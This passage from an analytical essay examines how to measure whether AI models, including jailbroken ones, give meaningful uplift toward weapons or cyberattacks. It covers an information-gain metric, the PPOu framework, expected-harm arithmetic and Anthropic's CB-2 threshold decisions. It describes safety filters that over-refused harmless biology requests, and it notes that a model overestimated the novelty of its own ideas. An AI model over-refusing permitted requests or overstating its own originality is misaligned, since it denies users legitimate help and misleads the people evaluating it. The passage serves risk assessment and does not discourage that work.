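Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, give this view a mathematical form. They measure how much a conversation with a model changes what the asker believes. The tester picks a question with a known correct answer and records how probable the asker thinks that answer is, before and after the conversation:

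information gain = p(after) × log( p(after) / p(before) )

The logarithm is zero if the belief hasn't changed and grows as the asker becomes more confident in the correct answer. It would be misleading by itself, because a rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold and have the same logarithm, but only the first asker now more or less knows the answer. Multiplying the logarithm by the final belief corrects this. With natural logarithms, the first rise scores 1.98 and the second 0.02. If several answers would serve the asker's purpose, the tester adds up their scores.

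The railway example shows how the same public fact can have very different scores. Four people want to know at which of four possible times the last train leaves Highmoor. The time is in the published timetable, and a chat model gives three of them the right answer and the fourth a wrong one.

| Asker | Belief in the correct time before | Belief after | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A traveller with no idea | 25% | 97% | 1.32 |
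| A traveller who has already searched the web | 90% | 97% | 0.07 |
| A guard who works on the line | 97% | 97% | 0 |
| A traveller with no idea, misled by the model | 25% | 5% | −0.08 |

The first traveller got almost everything they needed from the model, although all of it was already known. The second row suggests that testers could combine this measure with marginal risk by letting people search the web first and using their belief after the search as the starting point. The score would then reflect only what the model added to what people had found online.

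Glukhov and colleagues used small AI models as the askers instead of people, because software can read the probability a model gives to each possible answer, while human beliefs are much harder to measure. The questions were 744 multiple-choice items on biology, chemistry and computer security that safety filters had flagged, although the experts behind the test didn't consider them explicitly dangerous.

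The measure also needs a tester who already knows the correct answer, so it can't score a new finding until somebody has confirmed it. It covers only what people know, not what they can do with the knowledge or how much damage would follow, so learning the time of a train could score the same as learning a step in making a poison.

That last limit leads to the best argument against treating assembled public facts as harmful in themselves. Teachers and textbooks also select, arrange and correct facts. If harm were measured by the amount of help, a model would do the most harm when explaining ordinary biology to a keen student. Glukhov and colleagues show mathematically that a defence which limits how much an attacker can learn also makes the model less useful to honest users.

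Anthropic faced this problem in August 2026, when it made Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests because the filters were stopping too many harmless ones (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It kept the blocks on virology, toxicology and similar dual-use work. That seems a sensible compromise, since the same amount of help matters far more in some subjects than in others. But most people who ask about toxicology presumably have good reasons, and the remaining blocks can still stop them from getting answers.

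### Whether only completed tasks should count

Some people give little weight to answers of any kind and judge the harm by what anyone has managed to do with them. Kapoor and colleagues lean this way on biology, suggesting in a footnote that access to information may not be a major barrier to biological attacks and that the most effective defences may apply at later stages. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts argue similarly, because a novice would still have to get equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. The laboratory trial supports this view for mid-2025 models, since few people finished the core tasks with or without a model's help.

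Taken strictly, this standard would count only real attacks. That is a poor way to judge the worst attacks, because they are rare and the harm is done before they can be counted. The standard also fits computer attacks badly, since the model itself can complete much of the task. A milder version, which counts completed but harmless tasks, avoids the first problem but still does not count partial progress.

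*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) organizes the different kinds of evidence so that people don't have to pick one. It divides the assessment of a possible misuse into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use. Plausibility is whether the system can do the task at all, even once. Performance is how well and how cheaply the system does it, including whether it improves on other methods. Observed use is whether people use the system for that purpose.

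Much of the disagreement over jailbreaks comes from using evidence about one stage to answer a question about another. The covert tests of attack planning established plausibility, but people cited them as if they had measured performance. Accuracy tests and trials measure performance but don't show whether any attacker will use a jailbroken model. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) describes observed use by scientists whom Anthropic blocked for work that could support biological weapons, but the case doesn't show how much the model helped them.

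Goldstein and Sastry think that if a model can design new harmless chemicals, it could plausibly design harmful ones. By that standard, the proofs and software flaws of 2026 make it plausible that a strong model could produce a new finding on a dangerous subject, though how well it would do so is still unknown. Goldstein and Sastry also warn that a failed test may only mean that the testers hadn't found the right way to ask, so they recommend a safety margin for models that come close.

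### Attempts, success rates and severity

A calculation with invented numbers shows why these stages have to be put together. The expected harm from a type of attack, meaning the average harm if the same situation occurred many times, is:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose 200 people a year attempt an attack and 1% succeed, which makes two successes. If a new model raises the success rate to 1.5%, the number of successes rises by 50%, but that is only one more a year. If the model also makes the attack look easier, so that 300 people try it, the expected number of successes rises to 4.5 a year.

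| Situation | Attempts | Success rate | Expected successes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 200 | 1% | 2 | |
| The model raises the success rate | 200 | 1.5% | 3 | +1 |
| It also attracts more people | 300 | 1.5% | 4.5 | +2.5 |
| Defenders then improve | 300 | 0.9% | 2.7 | +0.7 |

More than half of the increase in the third row would not have occurred if the number of attempts had stayed the same. No trial with volunteers can measure that share, because the researchers decide how many people take part. Only records of real misuse could show it, and they are incomplete. The last row shows that defenders can push the success rate below its original level and still face more successful attacks than before.

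Even the change in the success rate would be hard to detect. A trial would need about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1.5% success rate from a 1% rate at the usual significance level. The laboratory trial had 153 people in total.

Severity can outweigh all of this. If each successful attack in the example kills four people, the 2.5 extra successes mean ten extra deaths a year. In a second example, 200 people attempt an attack that could start an epidemic and kill a million people, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. If a model raises that chance to 1.5 in 100,000, the ratio is the same as before and the expected number of extra successes is only 0.001. But the expected number of extra deaths is 1,000, a hundred times as many as in the first example.

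This reasoning explains why people who worry about epidemics aren't reassured by small effects. But nobody knows these numbers. Confirming such a tiny change in the success rate would take nearly eight million people in each group, and if the true change were a hundredth as large, the totals for the two attacks would be equal. Anyone can get an alarming total by choosing a large enough disaster. The calculation is most useful for showing which guess the conclusion depends on.

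### Where developers draw the line

AI companies have to decide how to protect a model before anyone knows how attackers will use it. Their policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues describe how three companies first applied these thresholds to weapons in 2025.

| Company | What the threshold covers | First models to bring extra safeguards | Grounds for the decision |
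|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ability to "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking | Precaution, in the absence of definitive evidence |
| Anthropic | Knowledge and abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out that further tests would show it had reached the threshold |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical Capability Levels" in several fields | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | An early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk |

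None of the three companies waited for a completed attack, or even firm evidence that its model had reached the threshold. OpenAI's threshold refers to existing ways of doing harm, so a model can reach it without offering anything new. Google's alert provides the kind of safety margin that Goldstein and Sastry recommend.

Anthropic's current policy comes closest to separating recombination from new findings. Under this policy, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 capabilities if it could functionally replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel ones. Anthropic puts strict biology filters even on models that have reached only CB-1, so it evidently doesn't accept that help with known weapons is harmless because the information is public.

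CB-2 depends on whether a model can stand in for scarce experts, so it doesn't exactly match the idea of a new finding. A model might produce one original idea about a weapon but lack the judgement to develop it, which would leave it below CB-2.

Anthropic has placed each of its strongest models below CB-2, with varying confidence. In its June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" for Mythos 5, and said that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In early September, it placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 was also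 below the threshold.

The definition of CB-2 changed in the same year. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a site that tracks companies' terms, the threshold used to cover models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new version requires a model to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet, since a model could greatly help a competent team without replacing the best specialists in the world. Mythos 5, which Anthropic thought could significantly help well-resourced attackers, might have met the old threshold.

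In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but doubts the method behind it. In Anthropic's tests, people worked with the model on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals, and experts graded their reports. No report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have done the task within 16 hours without the model.

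Mowshowitz asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold. If no number is set, each model can score a little better than the last without ever crossing it. Mowshowitz also doubts that these tests would predict a sudden jump in ability. As in the covert tests of attack planning, the time savings are only estimates, because no second group attempted the task without the model.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 is "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and tends to overestimate how new a minor variation on existing work is. This is a reason to be careful with claims that a chat model produced an original idea, particularly when the claim comes from the model itself.

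An earlier assessment, the *Review of the CB risk determination* for Mythos 5.1, published by MCNAIR, similarly agrees that the model was probably below CB-2 but finds the evidence thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the most important tests, and only three commented on chemical weapons. The review also says that one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, may have underestimated the model. By its calculation, the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, so a model that would do better with more computing time could seem safer than it is.

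### What secrecy does to the evidence

The review's most serious complaint is that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of its chemical and biological claims, although it had given outsiders a version of Mythos 5.1 to assess for other risks. Readers can't check these claims themselves, because nobody should publish the details they would need.

Some of this secrecy is unavoidable. Bengio and colleagues point out that researchers who study whether AI can help with weapons, or who publish their results, may accidentally break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Governments also classify much of what they know about other states' use of AI. Researchers therefore publish their results in varying detail or not at all. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is also redacted.

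Secrecy makes it especially hard to settle whether jailbroken answers are new. Someone who says that an answer was already public could prove it by naming the source, but that would tell attackers where to look. If the claim is instead that a model produced an original idea, the idea can't be published, so specialists in other fields can't recognise it from an old paper. Readers have to take both kinds of claim on trust. Companies also have an interest in the outcome, and readers can't tell whether a missing passage was dangerous or only embarrassing.

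Goldstein and Sastry propose that an independent body oversee the testing, either under contract to the companies or because the law requires it. This body could vet each expert once, so that each company doesn't have to, and set common rules for dangerous information. They compare it to the American institute that crash-tests cars for insurers. They also suggest that nondisclosure agreements may deter outside testers from speaking up when a company misdescribes their results. The body could help prevent this by deciding when such agreements are necessary.

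The biosecurity organisation SecureBio has already reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports with access to unpublished data and published its conclusions, and MCNAIR calls for the same for every major model. Companies could also publish the number of experts, the results of a comparison group and the score that would have crossed the threshold without helping attackers. They could announce that score before the tests begin.
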